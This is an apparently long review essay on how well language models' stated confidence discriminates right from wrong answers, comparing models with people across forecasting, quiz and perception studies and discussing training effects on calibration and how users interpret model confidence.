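For football, suppose the favourites' chances are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.75. Two values drawn at random from an even spread differ on average by a third of its width, here 0.083. The mean is 0.625, so the denominator is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.9375, and the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.083 / 0.9375 = 0.59. A judge who knew these chances would pick 62.5% of the winners, within the range of 57% to 66% that people and chatbots achieved. A spread from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the ceiling to 0.66, but a judge with that information would pick 70% of the winners, more than either chatbot or the average person.

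Cash and colleagues note that conventional guidelines would class all the football AUROCs as failing or poor. A judge who knew the exact odds of every game in the first example would get a similar grade. If the ceiling is 0.59 and chance is 0.50, people's pooled AUROC of 0.52 covers about a quarter of the range between them, ChatGPT's 0.55 covers a little over half, and Bard's 0.60 covers all of it. The chatbots' shares are very uncertain because their confidence intervals are wide.

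People's low scores also made it very hard for a chatbot to do significantly worse. It would have needed a pooled AUROC below about 0.42 in football or about 0.48 in the Oscars, which would mean that it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The quizzes had the same problem. The sketch game, where people reached 0.79, was the only task in which a chatbot could have discriminated reasonably well and still have been clearly worse than people.

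The formula also applies to factual questions if p is the chance that an answer is right given what the judge knows. A quiz on which everyone is guessing therefore has as low a ceiling as a series of coin flips.

### How people treat the two kinds

Research on people alone provides better evidence that the kind of uncertainty matters. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six had to catch a coloured block that would come through one of two doors. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn the block but kept it hidden, most put out just one tray, although they knew no more than before.

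Fox and Ülkümen predict that adults will state more extreme probabilities when uncertainty is epistemic. Someone fairly sure that France is a little larger than Spain can give that claim a probability close to 100%, because even a small difference settles the question. Someone equally sure that Norway has a slightly better football team than Sweden might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a match between them.

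*Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) reports four studies that tested this prediction. The studies measured extremity as the distance of a stated probability from 50%. Participants also rated how knowable, rather than random, each outcome seemed on a seven-point scale.

In the first study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 upcoming tournament games and rated how knowable each outcome was. For the same game, probabilities were 3.7 percentage points more extreme for each extra point of knowability. In the quarter of ratings nearest the knowable end, 16% of the probabilities were 0% or 100%, compared with none in the quarter nearest the random end.

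The second study covered 12 subjects, from the sizes of oceans to a coming baseball game, with 205 participants. The correlation between a subject's average knowability and the average extremity of the answers was 0.91. But different subjects also differ in how lopsided the questions are. The Atlantic is much larger than the Indian Ocean, while two baseball teams may be nearly equal. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate the strength of each option, such as the size of an ocean or the quality of a team, and modelled the stated odds as

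odds of A over B = (strength of A / strength of B)ᵏ

A higher k means the same difference in strength produces a more extreme probability. k also rose with knowability (correlation 0.88).

Their third study is the most useful for the conjecture because it kept the material constant. The 199 participants compared pairs of American cities in two blocks, judging which city had the higher average temperature the previous year in one and which was warmer on an arbitrarily chosen day of that year in the other. They rated the yearly question as more knowable (4.96 against 4.35) and gave probabilities that were 4.8 points more extreme for it. The estimated k was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the day. With these values, someone who rated one city as twice as warm as another would give it an 82% chance of being warmer for the year and 74% for the day.

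The fourth study tried to change how knowable the weather seemed to 100 students. Before forecasting it, half looked for a pattern in a sequence of letters, and half guessed at a sequence described as random. Those who looked for a pattern made forecasts that were 2.9 points more extreme (p = 0.035, or about 0.07 with a two-sided test). However, the two groups' knowability ratings did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the exercise worked as intended.

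Greater extremity did not make people reliably more or less accurate overall. In the three studies where Tannenbaum and colleagues could check the answers, neither the share of correct picks nor the Brier score changed reliably with knowability. The Brier score did not change reliably because two of its components had opposite effects on it. In the second study, the reliability term rose from 0.006 in the least knowable quarter of judgments to 0.020 in the most knowable, which means worse calibration, but resolution also improved, from 0.025 to 0.059.

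Binning may partly explain the better resolution under epistemic uncertainty, which sounds like the human advantage that Cash and colleagues have in mind. If a forecaster gives one group of events 55% and another 58%, both fall in the same ten-point bin, 51% to 60%, and the analysis treats them as one group. Doubling k turns the forecasts into 60% and 66%, which fall in different bins, so measured resolution can rise even though the forecaster ranks the events exactly as before. The AUROC would not change. The studies thus give good evidence that perceived knowability affects calibration, but much weaker evidence that it affects discrimination.

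They also suggest that the two quizzes were poorly suited to detecting an effect, because the participants were close to guessing. Knowability made more difference to people who felt they knew a subject well than to those who felt ignorant of it, although this result was tentative (combined p = 0.035).

Cash and colleagues compared people's and chatbots' confidence item by item in the three epistemic studies. If people relied on cues that chatbots lack, the two should often have been confident about different items. But in the sketch game, people's average confidence correlated at 0.88 with ChatGPT-4's across the 20 words. The correlations between people's confidence and the chatbots' ranged from 0.17 to 0.46 in the trivia quiz and from 0.46 to 0.71 in the university quiz. These averages can't rule out private cues, because averaging hides differences between people, such as when one person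 recognises an owl and another doesn't. Still, agreement was closest in the sketch game, where people had the most to gain from such cues.

### Whether models separate chance from ignorance

If the kind of uncertainty affects people's confidence, we should also ask whether models distinguish the two kinds at all. A single stated probability can't show this. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both put the chance of heads at 50%. The first still knows little about the coin's bias, while the second knows it well and is uncertain mostly because of chance. The difference appears when they see more tosses. An ideal observer who starts by assuming that every bias is equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) of landing heads. One more head raises the estimate from 50%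 to 60% after two tosses, but only to 51% after 40.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this idea to test nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model earlier tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts, then added new tosses, usually 16, and measured how far its estimate moved. They express the weight of the earlier evidence as a number of tosses:

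weight = new tosses × (influence of the old share of heads / influence of the new share)

If 16 new tosses have half as much influence as the earlier ones, the earlier tosses have a weight of 32. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses have a weight of 64, whether they are written out or given as counts. For the models, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when written out and 9 to 151 when given as counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, counts had a weight of a few dozen whether they summarized 8 tosses or 64.

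So a model can give a sensible probability without keeping track of how much evidence supports it. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the conversation, however, the weight was between 58 and 67 in both forms, so the models could evidently use the amount of evidence once it was written down. People also have trouble taking the amount of evidence into account. Li and colleagues cite Griffin and Tversky's finding that human confidence depends more on how strongly evidence points one way than on how much of it there is. The coin study did not give people the same task or require the models to say which kind of uncertainty they faced.

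Most other research estimates the two kinds of uncertainty from outside the model. A standard method compares many versions of a model and treats their disagreement as epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fails for a single chatbot because there are no other versions to disagree with it. The calculation then counts all its uncertainty as aleatory, including whatever comes from missing knowledge. *Uncovering Confident Failures* avoids this problem by asking several models of similar size. It uses the variation among one model's repeated answers as the aleatory part and the extra disagreement between models as the epistemic part. The sum predicted correctness with a higher AUROC than the aleatory part alone, mainly because other models often disagree with an error that one model repeats every time. This helps a user find errors, but it doesn't show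 that any one model could have reported the difference between its epistemic and aleatory uncertainty.

Inconsistent labels for the kinds of uncertainty make the results harder to combine. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a model to sort wrong answers to factual questions into two classes. Answers with confident reasoning count as "epistemic" errors, and answers with hedging or admitted guessing count as "aleatoric". But in the psychologists' sense, a person who admits to guessing the capital of Peru is expressing epistemic uncertainty.

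Fox and Ülkümen report that people tend to say "I'm 90% sure" about facts and "there's a 90% chance" about random events. A simpler test would be to see whether models make the same distinction. Models that do might only be repeating a habit of speech from their training text, so researchers would also have to compare the wording with how the models revise their estimates.

### An experiment that would test the conjecture

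The comparison of yearly and daily temperatures would be a good starting point. The same people and models could answer both questions about the same pairs of cities in the same weeks, choosing between two options and rating their confidence from 50% to 100%. Researchers would choose the pairs so that people and models were equally accurate on the yearly question. The daily question would require the same knowledge of climate but add chance, and researchers could measure how much from weather records.

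That last figure is essential because chance alone shrinks any human advantage. Suppose the city that is warmer on average is also warmer on three quarters of days. A judge who gets 70% of the yearly questions right and gives the same answers to the daily ones will get 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of those right. Suppose people and a model both do this and keep the same confidence ratings. If their AUROCs on the yearly questions are 0.80 and 0.70, their AUROCs on the daily questions will be 0.63 and 0.59. The human lead drops from 0.10 to 0.04 even though neither has changed in how well it can judge its own knowledge.

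A smaller human lead under aleatory uncertainty would support the conjecture only if the lead shrank by more than expected from the weather records. To distinguish a lead of 0.04 from none, people and models would each have to answer roughly 2,800 different questions, far more than the 150 games or nine awards in the original studies. Researchers would also need to test several models rather than one model many times, and to fix the direction of the AUROC in advance.

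The temperature questions vary chance, but people may draw on memories of a city's climate for both versions. Another part of the experiment would have to vary what judges can recall. News events could do this for models, because a model may remember an event from before its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, but must forecast a later one. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), the models' average Brier score worsened from 0.11 on forecasting questions from before the cutoff to 0.24 on those from after it. For people on Metaculus, the scores were 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The models' scores also jumped at a different date for each model, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, as expected if memory caused the change.

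Questions about events before a model's cutoff do not always test its memory, though. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models about scientific advances from before and after their cutoffs. The models were close to chance in both periods at judging whether an advance would happen. The four models with results from both periods were only 3 to 6 percentage points worse after the cutoff at identifying which method would achieve it. The models had probably never learned about many of the earlier advances, so researchers would have to check that a model can recall at least some of the answers before treating the earlier questions as a test of memory.

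The Metaculus forecasts don't complete the comparison either, because people made them within two weeks of each question's opening, before they knew the outcome. Only the models both forecast and remembered events. A full test would also ask people about events that had already happened, including some they had followed in the news and half forgotten. Both people and models would pick an outcome and state their confidence, so that researchers could calculate the same type 2 AUROC for remembered and predicted events.

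## What a model's stated confidence is based on

A model can be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones without knowing anything about itself. Almost any person or model finds it easier to name the capital of France than the capital of Palau, so a model that has learned which kinds of question are usually hard will discriminate fairly well. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model monitors its own knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for better evidence by asking many models about the same questions. If a model's confidence reflects self-knowledge, it should predict that model's successes better than it predicts those of other models.

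### Twenty models, one sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks with 421 to 1,000 questions each. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, ordinary and olympiad mathematics, and scientific programming. The general-knowledge questions came from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, with the passages that contain the answers removed. Before each model attempted a question, Moran and Whiting asked it whether it could answer the question, yes or no.

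Two models can rank questions similarly by difficulty and still often disagree, because one answers yes more readily. Suppose ten questions run from easy to hard, and model A answers yes to the easiest eight and model B to the easiest three. They disagree on five questions, and each time A answers yes and B answers no. Moran and Whiting therefore assume that a model answers yes when a hidden signal passes a cut-off, and they estimate the correlation between two models' hidden signals (the tetrachoric correlation). They then use factor analysis to measure how much of the variation one common scale can explain.

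On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how often they answered yes. The pattern was weaker for academic subjects and law. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

The shared confidence scale followed actual difficulty only loosely. SQuAD questions' positions on it correlated at 0.59 with their positions on a similar scale of performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. Some of that drop is a statistical effect of cutting off both ends of a scale, which lowers most correlations.

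Models that answered yes more often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. But the models that answered yes most often were not reliably the most accurate.

### When one model is confident and another is not

The main test compares two models at a time:

1. For each question, record whether only A said yes, only B did, or they gave the same judgment.
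2. Record whether only A got the question right, only B did, or they had the same result.
3. Calculate how well the first list predicts the second across all questions, using Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

A positive value means that the more confident model tends to do better. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on ordinary mathematics. Moran and Whiting call this measure "pairwise calibration" and define calibration as whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly. That is discrimination in the terms used here, so their results don't show whether the models are calibrated in the usual sense.

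The values are less negligible than they look, because the models often differ in confidence on questions that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose two equally accurate models differ in confidence on a fifth of the questions, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions, both where their confidence differs and where it doesn't. A τ-b of 0.037 would then mean that when they differ in confidence and only one is right, the more confident model is right about 60% of the time.

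Two further checks provide stronger evidence. A weak model that answers "no" more often than a strong one produces a positive τ-b just by being less confident overall, without knowing which questions it will miss. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship vanished on every benchmark except ordinary mathematics. They also paired model A's judgment and result on one question with model B's on a different question. On most benchmarks, this raised τ-b well above its value when both models answered the same question. Each model's confidence therefore does predict its own results, but mostly because it tracks the question's difficulty, which cancels out when both models answer the same question.

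In ordinary mathematics, the more confident model did better even among models of similar accuracy. This effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median effect was 0.129. Pairs in which both models were of the same type showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how the attempt had gone.

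Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as assessing an ability without using it, so they don't count a judgment based on a real attempt. This distinction matters less to a user, because such a judgment is still evidence about that particular model. The definition also limits what the study implies for the quizzes and forecasts described earlier, where models rated answers they had already given. Moran and Whiting did ask some questions afterwards, but these were about whether the model could have succeeded without the extra material.

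### What a yes or no can miss

A yes can mean 55% confidence or 99%. If model A would have given 95% and model B 60%, both answer yes and the comparison treats them as equally confident, so it misses any self-knowledge reflected in that difference. Moran and Whiting chose the yes-or-no format because models from different companies use percentage scales differently. They also set the temperature to zero, which can make a marginal preference look like a firm one.

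To get a finer measure, they asked one or two models per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times at a higher temperature and used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence. The table compares how well three signals predicted whether the model would be right, measured by AUROC.

| Benchmark and model | Model's own share of yeses | Share of yeses across all models | Classifier reading the question and the model's reasoning |
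| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law: Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics: GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Academic subjects: GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Programming: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olympiad mathematics: Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge: Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge: GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The vote of all the models predicted a model's success at least as well as its own repeated judgments did. This fits the idea that models judge difficulty in similar ways, but a model could still have information about its own chances that the others lack. Averaging many judgments cancels individual errors, so the vote can be more accurate than the model's own judgment even when the model has such information. A better test would be whether combining the model's own judgment with the vote predicts its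 success better than the vote alone.

The classifier counts simple features, such as hedging words and the length of the model's reasoning before its yes or no. It beat the model's own judgment in four of the seven rows, so the reasoning apparently contained signs of error that the final judgment didn't use. For instance, longer reasoning tended to come with wrong answers. But the classifier had an unfair advantage, because the researchers trained it on which answers were right. In law, a version given only the question reached 0.66.

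### Looking for private knowledge inside the model

Two other studies trained predictors of correctness instead of asking models for a judgment. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. When they saw only the question, the two models predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's results. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, perhaps because Qwen was better at spotting wrong answers.

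*Masked by Consensus* (2026) found some private knowledge, meaning information about whether a model's answer is right that is in its own internal activations but not in another model's. The study trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict whether a model's answer was right, using either that model's activations or a different model's. A random sample of questions is a poor test because models tend to get the same ones right, which makes another model's activations nearly as informative. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes that read the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%.

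Moran and Whiting also looked at disagreements between models and found almost nothing, but they relied on the models' stated confidence. The two results are compatible if a model has a little private information about its answers that its stated confidence mostly does not reflect. The representation of confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 could contain such information, or it could reflect only the question's apparent difficulty.

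### Where people and chatbots misjudge the same items

People may partly share this sense of difficulty. In their sketch and quiz experiments, Cash and colleagues calculated each group's accuracy and overconfidence for every item, then correlated the results between groups.

| Correlation across items | Sketches | Trivia | University |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: people and chatbots | 0.87 (ChatGPT), 0.52 (Gemini) | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
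| Overconfidence: people and chatbots | 0.91 (ChatGPT), 0.41 (Gemini) | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| Accuracy: pairs of chatbots | 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.82 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Overconfidence: pairs of chatbots | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

The 0.91 correlation may arise mostly because people and ChatGPT found the same drawings hard, rather than because they judge themselves in the same way. If both gave every drawing 70% confidence, their overconfidence on each drawing would be 70% minus their accuracy on it, so their overconfidence would correlate exactly as their accuracy did. The correlations for overconfidence do closely follow those for accuracy in all three experiments.

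The same reasoning applies to the near-zero correlations on trivia, where people and chatbots got different questions right and were therefore overconfident on different questions. With only 22 questions, a measured correlation of 0.10 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5.

Most of the correlations between people and chatbots are below 0.7, a common standard for agreement between two rounds of the same test. Cash and colleagues infer that the underlying processes are not identical. They are probably right, but the correlations are weak evidence, because two judges who used the same process but knew different facts would also be overconfident on different questions. The chatbots' agreement with one another on trivia is better evidence. Most pairs of chatbots were confident about similar questions (correlations of 0.29 to 0.64) but agreed much less with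 people, so their agreement doesn't come simply from sharing the human sense of what is hard.

### Numbers, words and token probabilities

A model's measured confidence also depends on the method used to measure it. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, applied several methods to the same models. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. To score hedging phrases such as "probably", the team trained a small model on people's ratings of how confident such phrases sound.

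| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-235B: ECE | Qwen3-235B: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4: ECE | Claude Sonnet 4: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stated number | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wording of an ordinary answer | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Wording after a request to hedge when unsure | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 0.32 | 0.60 | – | – |
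| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.43 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.30 | 0.75 | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 appears unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones when asked for a number, but appears to do so well when asked to hedge. Part of this gap may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence in the AUROC and leave out of the ECE. A model therefore scores better on both measures if it replies "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong.

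Token probabilities gave the best discrimination for Qwen but poor calibration. But they don't always discriminate better than a stated number. On the same questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.73 with a stated number and 0.71 with token probabilities. Liu and colleagues compare M-ratios from two studies, which were roughly 0.85 to 1.05 with token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 with stated confidence. The studies used different models and tasks, so the difference may not be due entirely to how confidence was measured.

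Stated numbers also cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. If a model gave the same value to 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, its AUROC couldn't exceed 0.68, even if it sorted the rest perfectly.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. A range of 0 to 20 improved metacognitive efficiency, while moving the end points closer together made it worse. The models kept choosing round numbers even when the range was irregular. The quizzes run by Cash and colleagues used a scale from 50% to 100%, so some of the chatbots' low AUROCs there may be partly due to the scale.

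### Whose answer it appears to be

The six open models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues stated confidence that was 18 percentage points higher on average when an answer appeared in their own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. The gap was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true" and 27 points when the models chose from a list running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures. If the models were simply flattering users, they would have rated the users' answers higher.

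In the main experiment, the models rated all four options of each multiple-choice question. Only one option could be right, so their confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, because this lowered the ECE by 0.18 for stated percentages. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The method helped less on tasks without listed options, lowering the ECE by an average of 0.08 on grade-school mathematics and 0.06 on questions about common misconceptions. All these gains could come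 from lower confidence overall, without the model getting any better at identifying its errors.

### How training raises confidence

Companies first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six models before and after this second stage. These are the average ECEs, again calculated over all four options of each question:

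| Source of the confidence | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The training raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.13, and putting the question in chat format raised it by another 0.03. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points over the same two steps, even though calibration got worse.

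The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, but *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) offers evidence about reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to produce responses that get high scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. The study gave reward models the same response with either a high or a low confidence score attached. All of the reward models tended to score the high-confidence version higher, some more strongly than others. Training on such scores pushes a model to state high confidence whether or not it is right, and the study found that models trained this way were consistently overconfident.

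Moran and Whiting suggest that the training of reasoning models creates a similar incentive. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, admitting uncertainty gets the same zero reward as a confident error, so guessing is always the better strategy. They did not test this explanation, and it applies more directly to refusing to answer than to stating a percentage.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

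Training may also improve stated confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B (trained the finished models further on a specific task). They had each model answer every training question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if answers that came up in eight of ten attempts were right 60% of the time, the model learned to state about 60% confidence in such answers.

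Fine-tuning lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by an average of 0.57 and raised its AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the subjects used in training. The largest drop in ECE was in grade-school mathematics, from 0.75 to 0.04. A starting ECE of 0.75 means the overconfident model got at most about a quarter of these easy problems right, probably because it answered without working them out. Accuracy barely changed, so greater skill can't explain the better discrimination.

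Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to new subjects and to a second format, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's confidence in single answers on three question sets it was not trained on.

| Test set and measure | Before | Trained on single answers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
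| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law: AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Common misconceptions: ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine: ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law: ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The gains from training on single answers carried over to new subjects but were much smaller there than on familiar ones. Discrimination improved on all three sets of questions, while calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions. Evidently, the link the model had learned between agreement and accuracy didn't hold for the misconception questions.

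The gains did not carry over between formats. Training on comparisons did not improve the AUROC for single answers, and training on single answers did not help the model pick the right question from a pair. Training on both gave GPT-4.1-mini the best AUROC on all three new sets. Llama's ratings of single answers also improved after joint training, but it did worse at comparisons than a version trained on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines rather than two ways of reporting one underlying signal.

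In a further test, the researchers left out the step that checked agreement against the right answers, so the model learned to state the raw level of agreement among its own answers. The AUROC hardly changed, but on familiar subjects the ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 in the full version. The model could therefore learn discrimination from its own consistency alone, but it needed the right answers to become well calibrated.

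The researchers also added small random variations to the training targets to discourage round numbers. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini then used 81 different confidence values instead of 12, but its AUROC across the trained subjects did not improve. Spreading out the values can improve discrimination only if the model has information that crowding was hiding.

How consistently a model answers is a fact about that model, so this training could in principle give it self-knowledge of the kind that Moran and Whiting failed to find. The training could also make the model better at estimating which questions are hard in general. Better AUROCs alone aren't enough to determine which happened. A direct test would be whether the fine-tuned model's confidence predicts its own results better than it predicts those of another, equally accurate model.

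## How people use a model's confidence

A model's confidence helps users only if they can perceive it. Chatbots usually answer in prose without giving a percentage, so people have to guess from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

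The researchers showed each of 122 American volunteers 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an early Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from token probabilities, which the volunteers never saw.

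In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps between the models and their readers. The calibration gap is how much worse calibrated people's confidence in the answers is than the model's own. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table also shows a condition in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

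| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE: GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC: GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The discrimination gap was large for all three models, but the calibration gap was small for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which meant including unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those that the volunteers saw. A volunteer who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain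 the result for PaLM 2, whose readers had the worst ECE, because that model was right on about half the questions in both the full set and the selection.

The discrimination gap may also be slightly overstated. The published formula gives no credit for ties, which are more common in people's confidence ratings than in token probabilities because people repeat round numbers. If the researchers applied the formula literally and a tenth of the pairs were ties, counting each tie as half would raise people's AUROC by 0.05, but most of the gap would remain.

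In the multiple-choice experiments, volunteers also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions, and the model was right on 39% of them. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not significantly better at spotting the model's errors.

All three models are several generations old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller with current ones.

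### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while an answer with only a statement of certainty had about nine.

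The stated certainty and the length of the explanation both strongly affected how much people believed the answer, but longer explanations didn't help them find errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement of certainty alone, which is not a meaningful difference. Both values are low partly because the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

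To estimate the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two already agreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65% and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%. The calibration and discrimination gaps between people and the models narrowed in all three cases, and for GPT-4o mini, people's expected calibration error (ECE) fell below the model's.

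These improvements are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.65 and their ECE 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

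However, matched wording did not lead people to choose better answers. They recognised more of the doubtful answers but didn't know the right ones. A model's warning is therefore of little use to someone who has no other way to find the answer.

### How confident AI seems to people

People also judge a system's confidence when the system doesn't express it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this, each with 52 to 113 participants. In most of them, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. They believed the agent was either a person or a machine, but the same rules generated the behaviour of both.

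| Task and description of the machine | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a pattern: robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast and regular responses: robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| The same: computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Comparing the populations of two countries: algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face: algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

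The machine seemed more confident in every task except naming emotions, where there was no clear difference overall. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and infer confidence from that expectation. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms then switched to 65% accuracy, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). Beliefs about accuracy can therefore make an algorithm seem more confident, although this difference was less than half the size of those in the pattern-finding experiments.

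The label also changed behaviour in another experiment, where participants made their own choice, saw an adviser's, and could then switch. They switched in 30% of the cases where the two choices differed, and the odds of switching were about four times as high when the adviser was an algorithm.

None of these agents was a chatbot, and none explained its choices, so the effect may not be the same size for chatbots. But some of the cues could also mislead chatbot users. For example, participants attributed more confidence to faster responses, but a chatbot's speed depends partly on its size and how busy its servers are.

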